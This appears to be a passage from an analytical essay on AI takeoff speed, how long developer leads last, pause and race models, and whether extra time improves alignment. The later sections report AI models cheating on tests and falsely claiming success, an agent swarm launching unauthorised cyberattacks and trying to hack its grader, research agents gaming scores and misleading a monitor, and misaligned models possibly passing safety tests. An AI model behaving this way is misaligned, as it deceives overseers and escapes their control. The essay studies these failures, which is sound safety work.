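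Kokotajlo's argument starts with military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, once navies had iron-hulled steamships. In a dogfight, planes could keep shooting down planes built thirty years earlier until they ran out of ammunition. A few technologically advanced countries colonised much of the world. He concluded that since the Industrial Revolution began, a great power thirty years ahead of everyone else could have conquered them. No country got that far ahead. But if progress becomes 10 times faster, a three-year lead should give the same advantage as a thirty-year lead would have, and if it becomes 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 years (less than four months) should be enough.

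A common objection is that one project can't out-innovate the rest of the world. Kokotajlo replied that it doesn't need to. If every project can use all published discoveries and also keeps some of its own secret, the project with the most secrets can use more discoveries than any other, even if it makes only a small share of the world's discoveries.

Kokotajlo also thought secrets would be easier to keep than during the Industrial Revolution. England tried to stop its early industrial technology from spreading, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and expertise. England had to guard an entire economy for decades, whereas an AI company has to guard one organisation for a few years. He expected leaks to increase only a little in a takeoff, because the people and institutions that leak wouldn't become 10 times faster.

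### The flaw he found

A few months later, Kokotajlo realised that this argument contained a serious mistake. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with one measured in clock time.

He compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The previous section's example of a rival that follows the leader's path three months later works the same way.

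Suppose the leading project gets only 10% of its progress from its own discoveries and the other 90% from published work. In the analogy, most of the first car's acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The distance between them grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks a lot.

For example, suppose a project has 30 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 10 ideas a year. The project is three years ahead. If published research speeds up so much that the rival gains 100 ideas a year, the same 30 ideas give the project a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, it would need 300 ideas that its rival lacks.

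Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. In reply to a reader, he said his original argument now led to nearly the opposite conclusion, because this effect works more strongly against a decisive advantage when research is more widely distributed.

He still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive if a project could keep it, and that leads of this length are reasonably common. He also thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of an advantage. Such a company wouldn't have to defeat a government in a war if it could gain control of one through lobbying and activism. Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull far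 enough ahead of the others to win a war easily.

Another reader asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo answered that it might. If so, his mistake matters less for predictions about dominance, but it still matters a great deal for the safety argument, because a developer that wants to pause needs time. Even if its lead in ideas grew, a leader could lose most of the months it planned to spend on safety.

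### The catch-up equation

How long could a leader pause before a rival caught up? Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this by splitting the rival's progress into two parts:

rival's speed = own research + δ × gap.

The second part is diffusion, meaning everything the rival learns from the leader. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining capability gap, so the rival learns quickly when it is far behind and more slowly as the gap narrows.

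Suppose the leader and the rival both advance by 1 point a month, with the rival 6 points (six months) behind, and then the leader stops. Before the stop, the rival gains 0.2 points a month from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion, which makes δ about 13%.

| Months since the leader stopped | Gap | Rival's speed per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 points | 1.00 points |
| 3 | 3.5 points | 0.67 points |
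| 6 | 1.9 points | 0.45 points |
| 9 | 0.8 points | 0.30 points |
| 12 | almost 0 | 0.20 points |

The rival needs about twelve months to make up a six-month lag, because it keeps slowing down as it gets closer. If *a* is the speed of its own research and *G* is the gap when the leader stops, the catch-up time is

(1/δ) × ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*).

If the rival had made all its progress through its own research, it would have kept moving at 1 point a month and caught up in six months. So a leader has more time to pause if its rivals depend heavily on it.

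The leader could also slow down without stopping. At half its old speed, it would still advance faster than the rival could through its own research alone, so the rival would never overtake it. But the gap would shrink towards about 2.3 points, and the catch-up time would fall from twelve months to about seven. A leader that goes slowly for long enough would therefore have less time to pause later if it wants to.

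Gan's full model lets research speed up as AI improves and as developers acquire more chips. In it, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and provides 81% of the rival's progress at the start. Gan calculated both figures, rather than measuring them, by finding how much diffusion would make a six-month lag consistent with a twelve-month catch-up time. He took the lag and catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. With the simpler equation, a twelve-month catch-up time implies a diffusion share of 94% if the rival is four months behind, and 58% if it is eight months behind.

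The twelve-month figure also requires a rival that can do very little research by itself. Its own research is 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same date and level of capability. Gan assumes that quadrupling computing power doubles research speed, so the rival would reach this speed with 1.7% of the leader's computing power. The next table shows how the catch-up time falls when the rival is stronger. All five rivals start six months behind, and the last column converts research speed into computing power using the same assumption.

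| Rival's initial progress from diffusion | Own research compared with the leader's | Catch-up time | Equivalent share of the leader's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 months | 1.7% |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 months | about 7% |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 months | about 18% |
| 0% | 71% | 6.0 months | 50% |
| 0% | 100% | 4.4 months | 100% |

A rival with as much computing power as the leader catches up in less than six months, because it has twice as many chips as the leader had when the leader made the same progress. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, DeepCent has a fifth as much computing power as OpenBrain. If DeepCent used its chips as well as OpenBrain, its situation would be close to the one in the third row, and a leader that planned to pause for twelve months would have only seven or eight.

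Better security would help only modestly. In Gan's main example, halving the rate of diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the rival's own research by a quarter, perhaps by restricting its supply of chips, raises it to 13.5. The equation treats diffusion as a steady flow, so it doesn't cover the theft of a finished model, which could close the gap in a day.

### How long leads last now

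Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top position for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch counted 17 changes at the top from then to June 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median stay was about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 had the longest since GPT-4, at just over three months.

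A model's stay at the top isn't quite the same as its developer's lead. If another company releases the next top model, the stay is the time that company took to beat the score. If the same company releases it, the company's lead over its nearest competitor is longer than the stay. Even so, the top model changed 17 times in a little over two years, which doesn't suggest that any company could count on a long lead. A company that is seven weeks ahead of a rival and wants to resume work a month ahead can pause for only about three weeks.

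Developers that release their model weights aren't far behind either. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three months in Epoch's October 2025 estimate. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Anyone can download these models, so a newcomer with enough chips can start about four months behind the leader without stealing anything. Models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card lag by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

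The gap between countries has lasted longer. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to about the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. More recently, the AI Futures Project has used a similar lead of 4 to 8 months.

So the United States has kept its lead, even though no American company has kept a lead over the others. This fits Kokotajlo's two-car comparison and supports the earlier argument for a law that pauses every American company at once.

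But these measurements all come from leaders that kept advancing. If Chinese companies make most of their progress by learning from American ones, the lag would stay at about seven months while both advance, and the Chinese companies might need a year to catch up if the American ones stopped. If they rely on their own research, they could catch up in less than seven months after such a stop. The public scores are consistent with either possibility.

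### Unreleased models

A developer might finish a model months before releasing it, so public scores could understate its lead. If rivals also delay their releases, though, the delays partly cancel out:

true lag = public lag + leader's delay − rival's delay.

Suppose a rival matches the leader's public score two months later. If the leader waited five months before releasing its model and the rival waited one month, the rival's true lag is six months. If both waited three months, the true lag is two months, the same as the public one. If the rival waited longer than the leader, the true lag is less than two months.

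The leader probably has more reason than its rivals to delay a release. It can test a model for longer without losing its position, and as AI becomes better at AI research, the model's most valuable use may be inside the company. A rival trying to attract customers, or giving its models away to build a reputation, has reasons to release quickly. In Kokotajlo's 2019 picture of a gradual takeoff, the leading companies "go quiet" once progress starts to speed up. Public scores may therefore become a less reliable measure of the true lead when it matters most.

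Test scores can also make a follower look stronger than it is. Developers can train a model to do well on the kinds of questions in popular tests without making it equally good at AI research, which matters more for the takeoff.

Keeping a model private also protects the lead, because rivals can't copy answers they never see. But the leader doesn't know what its rivals are keeping private. It might be much further ahead than it thinks and pause too briefly, or it might lose its lead to a model it didn't know existed.

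### What a gradual takeoff provides instead

A gradual takeoff gives every developer more time, even if it eliminates the leader's advantage. In the previous section's example of a five-year takeoff, losing a three-month lead would lower the chance of finishing the safety work by only 1 percentage point.

This assumes that researchers can do useful work throughout the five years. If they can learn what they need only from systems that appear in the last six months, their chance of finishing without a lead falls from 82% to 8%. Issawiki raises this doubt about Christiano's claim that a slow takeoff lets people experiment with different approaches to safety. The first AGI might be very different from earlier systems, and methods that worked on those systems might fail on it.

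Warnings are more likely in a gradual takeoff. If AI changes the economy and armed forces for years before it becomes powerful enough to take over, voters, officials and developers will have time to see what it can do and where it fails. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* reports Bostrom's view that a slow takeoff should be reasonably safe, because people would have time to coordinate and solve alignment. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes a case for such a takeoff, and its authors found that case stronger than they had expected.

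But a warning helps only if people act on it. Yudkowsky doubts they would, and points to how slowly governments built vaccine factories during the Covid pandemic. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that a slow takeoff is more likely to end well overall but isn't safer in every way.

One way a gradual takeoff could be more dangerous is that a careful developer has to compete with other people's AI. In a fast takeoff, the first aligned system might face only humans, so it could be slow or restricted and still prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. In a gradual takeoff, it would face systems almost as capable as itself, some of them perhaps misaligned. Christiano concluded that a group using its AGI under tight restrictions couldn't perform a pivotal act, because others would have AGI that was nearly as good. A high alignment tax is therefore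 harder for a developer to accept in a gradual takeoff.

A gradual takeoff also gives governments years to negotiate a slowdown and set up inspections, but if the lead has eroded by then, the agreement will be harder to enforce. Gan finds that the closer two countries are in capability and computing power, the less time each has to respond if the other secretly resumes development. If the follower matches the leader's computing power but still lags by six months, deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in his main example.

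## A worked model of what a month of delay is worth

A month of delay gives researchers more time to make later systems safe, but it also means another month of living with existing systems. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, weighs these two effects. He uses the takeoff model behind his catch-up equation, but follows a single developer with no rival.

The takeoff starts when AI can do all the software engineering in AI research, and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed this takes 18 months. The developer's computing power doubles every six months. Half goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and the rest to serving customers. Progress speeds up as AI helps with the research, so the developer takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and three to cover the second.

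### The hazard equation

The hazard is the chance per month that people permanently lose control of AI, given that they haven't lost it already. If *C* is the capability of the best model and *S* is the safety knowledge that researchers have built up,

hazard = [*h*(*C*) + *k*(*C*) × speed] × exp(−*S*).

- *h*(*C*) is the **state hazard**, the danger of each month with a model of capability *C* in use.
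- *k*(*C*) × speed is the **step hazard**, the danger of moving to a stronger model that nobody yet understands. It depends on how much capability the developer gains that month, so it disappears during a pause.
- exp(−*S*) is the share of the danger that remains after safety research. It starts at 1, and every 0.69 added to *S* halves it. What researchers learn from weak models keeps protecting people from stronger ones.

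The safety yield is the amount that a month of safety research adds to *S*. Gan uses 0.0861, so each month of research removes about 8.3% of all later hazard, and eight months remove about half. The yield is lower when alignment is harder. Takeoff speed determines how many months researchers have to build up *S*.

The cumulative hazard, *H*, is the sum of the hazard over the whole takeoff, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*). Gan starts from a 75% probability at full speed, which makes *H* 1.386. Three-quarters of *H* comes in the last three months. The hazard rises from about 0.005 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end. Another month at that final rate would bring a 70% chance of catastrophe.

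### The value of a short pause

Suppose the developer stops capability research for a short time, continues its safety research, and then follows the path it would have taken anyway.

1. Each month of pause adds *m* to safety knowledge, which removes about that fraction of all later hazard. If *A* is the cumulative hazard still ahead, the saving is *mA*.
2. The current model stays in use, so each month also adds its state hazard, *w*.
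3. The net value of a month is therefore *mA* − *w*.

At the start of the takeoff, this comes to

0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235 ≈ 0.117.

Pausing at the first model adds very little risk, because that model is barely dangerous and almost all the hazard comes later. A one-month pause there would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%, and a twelve-month pause to 40%. A pause near the end of the takeoff would raise the probability.

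The 40% comes from the AI Futures Project, which judged that the risk would fall from 75% to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treated that regime as a twelve-month pause and worked out what yield would produce the same drop. The resulting 0.117 rests on those judgments, since nobody has measured the yield.

The result also depends on what the developer does with its chips during the pause. In Gan's fuller simulations, computing power keeps growing while the developer waits. A twelve-month pause lowers the risk to about 20% if the developer moves the chips it normally uses for capability research to safety research. If it uses all its chips to serve customers instead, the risk falls only to about 63%.

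### How the value changes with the safety yield

The next table applies Gan's formula to a one-month pause at the start of the takeoff. A model of a given capability is equally dangerous in every row before any safety research, and only the yield changes. (A whole month at the fitted yield saves slightly less than 0.117, because less hazard remains to remove as the pause goes on.)

| Safety yield, compared with Gan's | Catastrophe probability without a pause | Cumulative hazard saved by the pause | Fall in catastrophe probability |
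|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 99.6% | −0.002 | None (a tiny rise) |
| A quarter | 98% | 0.080 | 0.2 points |
| Half | 94% | 0.113 | 0.8 points |
| Three-quarters | 86% | 0.119 | 1.8 points |
| The same | 75% | 0.112 | 3.0 points |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 0.084 | 4.3 points |
| Twice | 32% | 0.058 | 4.1 points |
| Three times | 11% | 0.025 | 2.3 points |

If safety research achieves nothing, this kind of pause only adds exposure. An early pause can still help if computing power grows in the meantime, because the developer then spends less time at the most dangerous levels. As research becomes more productive, a month of it removes more of the hazard ahead. Beyond some point, the value of a month's delay falls again, because the developer learns so much during normal development that little hazard remains.

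People who say a lead matters most if alignment is hard but solvable would expect this pattern. But the peak depends on the measure. At half of Gan's yield, a month of delay removes about as much cumulative hazard as at the full yield, but it lowers the probability of catastrophe by less than 1 percentage point because so much other hazard remains.

The fall at high yields also occurs because, in the table, a higher yield makes development safer even without a pause. Gan also compares yields after adjusting how dangerous the models are, so that the risk without a pause is always 75%. A twelve-month pause with extra safety research then lowers the risk by 21 percentage points at a quarter of his yield, 35 at half, 55 at the full yield and 66 at one and a half times the yield. So someone who is sure that the risk without a pause is 75%, but unsure why, should value a pause more if they think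 safety research is more productive.

### What happens in a race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competition. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research, while safety research stays at 5%. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a large commercial prize, and labs that finish earlier are more likely to win it. A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

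A lab will accept another month of delay only if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least

*nr* + *κ*(*n* − 1)*π*,

where *n* is the number of labs. The first part reflects impatience. Each month of waiting costs a lab *r*, or 0.25% of what it stands to gain. But the lab counts only its own share of the harm from its research, so it demands a hazard reduction *n* times as large. The second part is the fear of losing the prize. It depends on *κ*, how much a head start matters (0.075 a month), and *π*, the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake (half, with three labs). For three labs the total is about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule that sets the same pace for every lab, nobody can gain on anybody else, and the industry as a whole would accept a month of delay for a reduction of only 0.25%.

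| | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, if speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that allows at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

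The figure for three labs is an assumption, because Gan set *κ* so that three labs would race at full speed. The other figures follow from it. He also assumes that the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs, so extra labs make the outcome worse only by making each lab move faster.

Computing power grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months, so by the end, even a research share of 0.06% amounts to more than the labs would use for research at the start of a full-speed takeoff.

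For a lab with no rivals, *n* is 1, so the fear of losing the prize disappears and only the 0.25% remains, as under the common rule. A lab that nobody could ever catch would therefore choose the 69-month takeoff and face a 6% risk. This supports the argument for a single leader, but such a lab would finish 51 months later than it could have, and no current lead is nearly that long. With 12 months to spare, the best common pace leaves a 47% risk. A developer could do better by moving its spare chips to safety research, which this version of the model doesn't allow.

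A lab with close rivals achieves much less by slowing down alone. If one of three labs adopts the 0.06% research share, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. But all the labs in this model start level and choose one research share for the whole takeoff, so the model can't show how a lab would behave if it could see that it was ahead and change its pace.

Racing also cancels part of the benefit of better safety research. If the yield were 25% higher, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at the old pace. But the three labs would respond by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, so the risk would fall only to 66%. For a similar reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for safety controls and outside audits but leaves each company free to choose its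 speed.

### Sharing every discovery

Labs in the model also slow down if each one publishes all its capability research immediately. They then all work from the same discoveries, so no lab can get ahead and speed doesn't help anyone win the prize. Each lab's research brings the whole industry's finish forward and adds to the danger in the same proportion, so each lab chooses the same balance between speed and danger that a common rule would set. The labs choose the 69-month takeoff even without a leader or a speed limit.

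This is almost the opposite of the usual argument for a lead, in which publication is a problem because it helps rivals catch up. In Gan's model, labs that publish everything slow down because they have no lead to protect. A close race between labs that keep their discoveries secret is more dangerous than either a lab with no rivals or a group of labs in which none can get ahead.

The sharing has to be complete and immediate. If labs publish after a delay, or keep some research private, they have a reason to race again. This part of the model leaves out foreign developers, who could also use the published work. It also assumes that pooling discoveries doesn't speed up research, so three labs that each devote 10% of their computing power to shared research progress only as fast as one lab doing the same alone. In practice they might avoid duplicating work and go faster, which would cancel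 some of the benefit.

### Faster and slower takeoffs

Gan repeats the calculations for a takeoff that would last 36 months at full speed, with the risk still at 75%. By his formula, a month of pause at the start is worth 0.116, almost the same as in the 18-month takeoff, because the total hazard ahead hasn't changed.

The length of the takeoff matters when labs slow down throughout it. A short takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so each extra month spent with dangerous models adds more risk. If a full-speed takeoff lasts nine months, another month of delay lowers risk by 11.0% through extra knowledge but raises it by 6.4% through exposure. If it lasts 18 months, the reduction is 10.8% and the increase is 2.6%. Labs therefore have less reason to slow down in a fast takeoff. In the next table, a head start is equally valuable whatever the length of the takeoff.

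| Full-speed takeoff | Research share of three racing labs | Their catastrophe probability | Catastrophe probability under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 95% | 77% | 10% |
| 18 months | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 36 months | 33% | 66% | 4% |

In the earlier example of a three-month lead, extra time was worth more in a fast takeoff, because the slow one was already much safer. Gan removes that difference by setting the full-speed risk at 75% in every case. His comparison can show how speed changes the incentive to wait, but not how much safer a slow takeoff would be overall.

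### If the risk is lower than 75%

The 75% risk, the 18 months and the three companies all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Many people would choose a lower risk. Gan also tries 25%, which Samotsvety, a forecasting group, gave in 2022 as the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. A common rule lowers the risk from 25% to about 4%, a drop of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 when the starting risk is 75%. A one-month pause at the start lowers it by about 1.8 points, compared with 3.0.

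The explanation for the race changes too. With a 75% risk, Gan attributes about 65% of the difference between racing and a common rule to the prize, and the rest to each lab ignoring the danger it creates for others. With a 25% risk, the prize accounts for about 44%. (These are averages, because the answer depends on which cause he removes first.)

Gan counts danger only until the end of the takeoff. If people could still lose control afterwards, knowledge gained during a pause would protect them for longer. Foreign rivals also matter. In his work on international agreements, Gan finds that some rules make a leading country's AI safer but raise the risk for the world if the country behind it keeps racing.

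He is the only author on all three papers, which share the same takeoff model, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. He discloses that he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, and says he checked all of its output.

### A different model of when developers slow down

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches some similar conclusions with a different model. Two firms that care only about profit each choose a development speed between 0 and 1, and can change it at any time. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed *g*, which is less than 1. There is no danger until the most capable system passes the threshold, and while it is above the threshold both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The number *g* combines alignment difficulty and takeoff speed, because it measures how fast safety improves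 compared with the fastest possible development.

A firm's profits grow at rate *α* as its own capability rises and shrink at rate *β* as its rival's rises. Suppose the firms are level and exactly at the safety threshold. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, there are three possibilities:

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), they can't sustain permanent restraint, because either would gain by racing ahead.
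- If it lies between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, they could settle into either racing or keeping pace with safety.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, they can sustain restraint, and racing forever no longer pays when the other firm does the same.

For example, suppose *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and the hazard is 0.3. If safety can advance half as fast as capability, the first boundary is 0.5 and restraint fails. If it can advance nine-tenths as fast, the second boundary is 0.2 and restraint can last. Faster safety progress makes restraint more attractive here because firms lose little by keeping to a safe pace. In Gan's race, by contrast, a higher yield makes labs speed up because less danger remains for a slowdown to remove.

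When one firm is ahead, whether it pauses depends on how far safety has fallen behind. If safety is only slightly behind, the leader can stop and let its rival catch up. Both firms then wait for safety to catch up and afterwards advance only as fast as it does. The leader gives up its whole lead because it expects the rival to show restraint once they are level. If safety is far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing, even though a pause would help safety most in this case.

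Whether the leader slows down can also depend on what it expects its rival to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader at the safety threshold faces a rival that will race whatever happens. Racing immediately is worth 0.3448 to the leader, while slowing until the rival catches up and then racing is worth 0.3396, so the leader races. It would have slowed down if it had expected the rival to slow down too.

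Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms keep new models private, because a cheating firm can get further ahead before its rival notices. In the middle range of hazards, restraint lasts only if new models become public soon enough.

Fudenberg and Koh don't estimate any of these quantities for real companies. They also assume that the safety threshold keeps rising whatever the firms do, so a pause always lets safety catch up, whereas Gan's model allows for safety research that achieves nothing.

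## Does extra time make AI systems safer?

Neither Gan nor Fudenberg and Koh measured how much safety researchers gain from a month of delay. The gain depends on how hard alignment is and on whether researchers can tell when they have fixed a problem.

### How hard alignment looks now

Current models often cheat when they can't do a task honestly. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute quote developers' own figures for coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures don't show how often the models cheat on ordinary work, or whether a far more capable system would try to escape human control. They still matter for alignment research, which is full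 of problems that may have no known solution. Bowkis and colleagues say this kind of behaviour appears to get worse as tasks get harder.

Models have also taken serious unauthorised action. In a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have caused catastrophic damage. He says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. These incidents show that a leading developer's safety measures can fail against today's models, but they are too few to establish how often agents would behave like this or how well stronger agents would hide it.

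Testing one agent at a time may miss some of the danger. Researchers at Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents do. A developer that plans to hand its research to thousands of cooperating agents would need to test them together.

Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* is more hopeful. It recommends testing each model for misalignment with about six largely independent methods, and returning to an earlier stage of training whenever a test finds a problem. Its author knew of essentially no naturally occurring case of misalignment that thorough testing clearly couldn't have caught. For example, tests on partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found cheating on coding tasks, which developers partly fixed by adjusting the training.

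That record is encouraging, but a misaligned model that passed every test wouldn't appear in it. The essay itself predicts that the approach will start failing once systems are substantially better than people at reasoning. Such systems may need new alignment methods, and they may get past the tests in ways no human thought of.

Repeated testing can also make a pass less meaningful. Suppose an aligned model always passes and a misaligned one has a 2% chance of passing. If each round of training has a 20% chance of producing an aligned model, the first model to pass is aligned about 93% of the time. If each round has only a 2% chance, that figure drops to about 50%, even with the same tests. More time lets the developer run more rounds, which makes an eventual pass more likely, but in that case the model that passes still has only about a 50% chance of being aligned. The number of failures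 would at least be a warning, since the first pass would take about 25 rounds on average instead of about five.

### Time, effort and better models to study

"More time for safety" can mean more calendar time, more work by researchers, or the chance for them to study and use stronger models. A developer can get one of these without the others.

Extra time helps somewhat by itself, because governments can debate what to do and developers can watch how their released models behave. Gan assumes that half of a lab's normal safety learning comes from sources like these and needs no dedicated computing power. Extra effort also helps, but he assumes diminishing returns. If a lab raises the share of its chips doing safety research from 5% to 100%, it uses 20 times as much computing power for that work but learns only about 2.7 times as fast.

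Access to stronger models may matter most in determining whether extra time improves safety. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents and had little ability to deceive or cheat. He says trying to solve their alignment problems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when developers don't.

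Stronger models can also do safety research. If they made all of it 20 times faster, a month of work late in the takeoff would produce as much as 20 months at today's pace, so a leader might save its lead for later. But the speed-up may apply only to work with results that are easy to check. Human review of everything else could then slow the research, just as waiting for experiments can slow a takeoff.

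The table shows how much this matters, assuming AI does the easily checked work 20 times faster while the rest continues at human speed.

| Share of safety work that is easy to check | Time needed to do a year's worth of work |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6.3 months |
| 80% | 2.9 months |
| 95% | 1.2 months |
| 97% | 0.9 months |
| 100% | 0.6 months |

A late month is worth more than an early year only if more than about 96% of the work is easy to check. Even when it is worth less than an early year, it might be worth more than an early month, which is often the real alternative for a developer with a limited lead.

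Waiting to pause also carries risk. In Gan's scenario, a developer at full speed passes the proposed limit on monthly risk after about 13 months of an 18-month takeoff. A pause in month 16 might be very productive, but people would already have faced risk above the limit in months 14 and 15.

### What automated researchers can do

The most direct evidence on whether AI can speed up safety work comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The August study had AI agents look for training methods to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour. (Its blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, has a title that drops the word "well-characterized", which is an important limit on the result.)

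| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request disguised to get past its safeguards |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
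| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model, after other agents had surveyed the existing research. Each agent worked in cycles for up to 48 hours:

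1. It read the survey and the other agents' results, then chose a method.
2. It wrote a short paper describing the method before seeing how well it worked.
3. A monitoring model read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate evaluator scored the result on three to five tests and shared the score with all five agents.

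The score was the share of the gap between the original model's performance and perfect performance that the method closed. Chen and colleagues combined the tests so that a method scored zero overall if it brought no improvement on one of them. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on another test that the agents didn't know about. The methods they selected also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size. Models trained with these methods did better than the original on almost every failure in Petri, an automated audit that puts a model in situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Using several different tests seems to have been essential, because methods developed against only one didn't generalise.

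Most of the methods adapted published work. Of the sycophancy methods, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Of the power-seeking methods, 95% trained it to prefer better answers over worse ones. The jailbreak methods combined safety training with edits to the part of the model's internal activity that controls refusal. In one trial on sycophancy, removing the literature survey cut the share of the gap closed from 29% to 21%. There would be no such literature for a new kind of failure.

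### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. They averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. At the paper's rates, five agents cost about $128 for that time, not counting the chips, while one researcher costs $1,200 for eight hours. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

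But the contest favored the agents, which could try a method, see the score and improve it, while the humans had to submit an idea without testing it. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and some of those scores were high by luck. If 150 equally good methods had random measurement errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest having humans choose what to measure, agents search for promising methods, and humans refine them. They also note that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better.

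Other work in 2026 found similar abilities. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, describe an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak with little human help. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, report that their agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This task is closer to the problem people will face when supervising AI more capable than they are.

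Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had been through only a small part of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that brought the model's score on the Petri audit to 65%. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. So a weaker model can help align a stronger one, at least when the difference in capability is small and a test can measure success. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the Petri audit, so the score isn't independent evidence that the model had become safer in general.

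A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by luck. In other cases, agents wrote training data that imitated the tests or tried to mislead the reviewer about what they were doing. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues selected came from attempts flagged for cheating. But they say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and an agent that was trying might avoid it much better.

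The results also cover only failures that researchers can already measure. The tests might not match how models behave in real use, and nobody checked whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. Some failures may appear only when an agent works for days. If each test took three days instead of half an hour, five agents working in parallel would need about three months to try 150 methods. Chen and colleagues therefore share Aschenbrenner's worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability.

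### Errors that nobody catches

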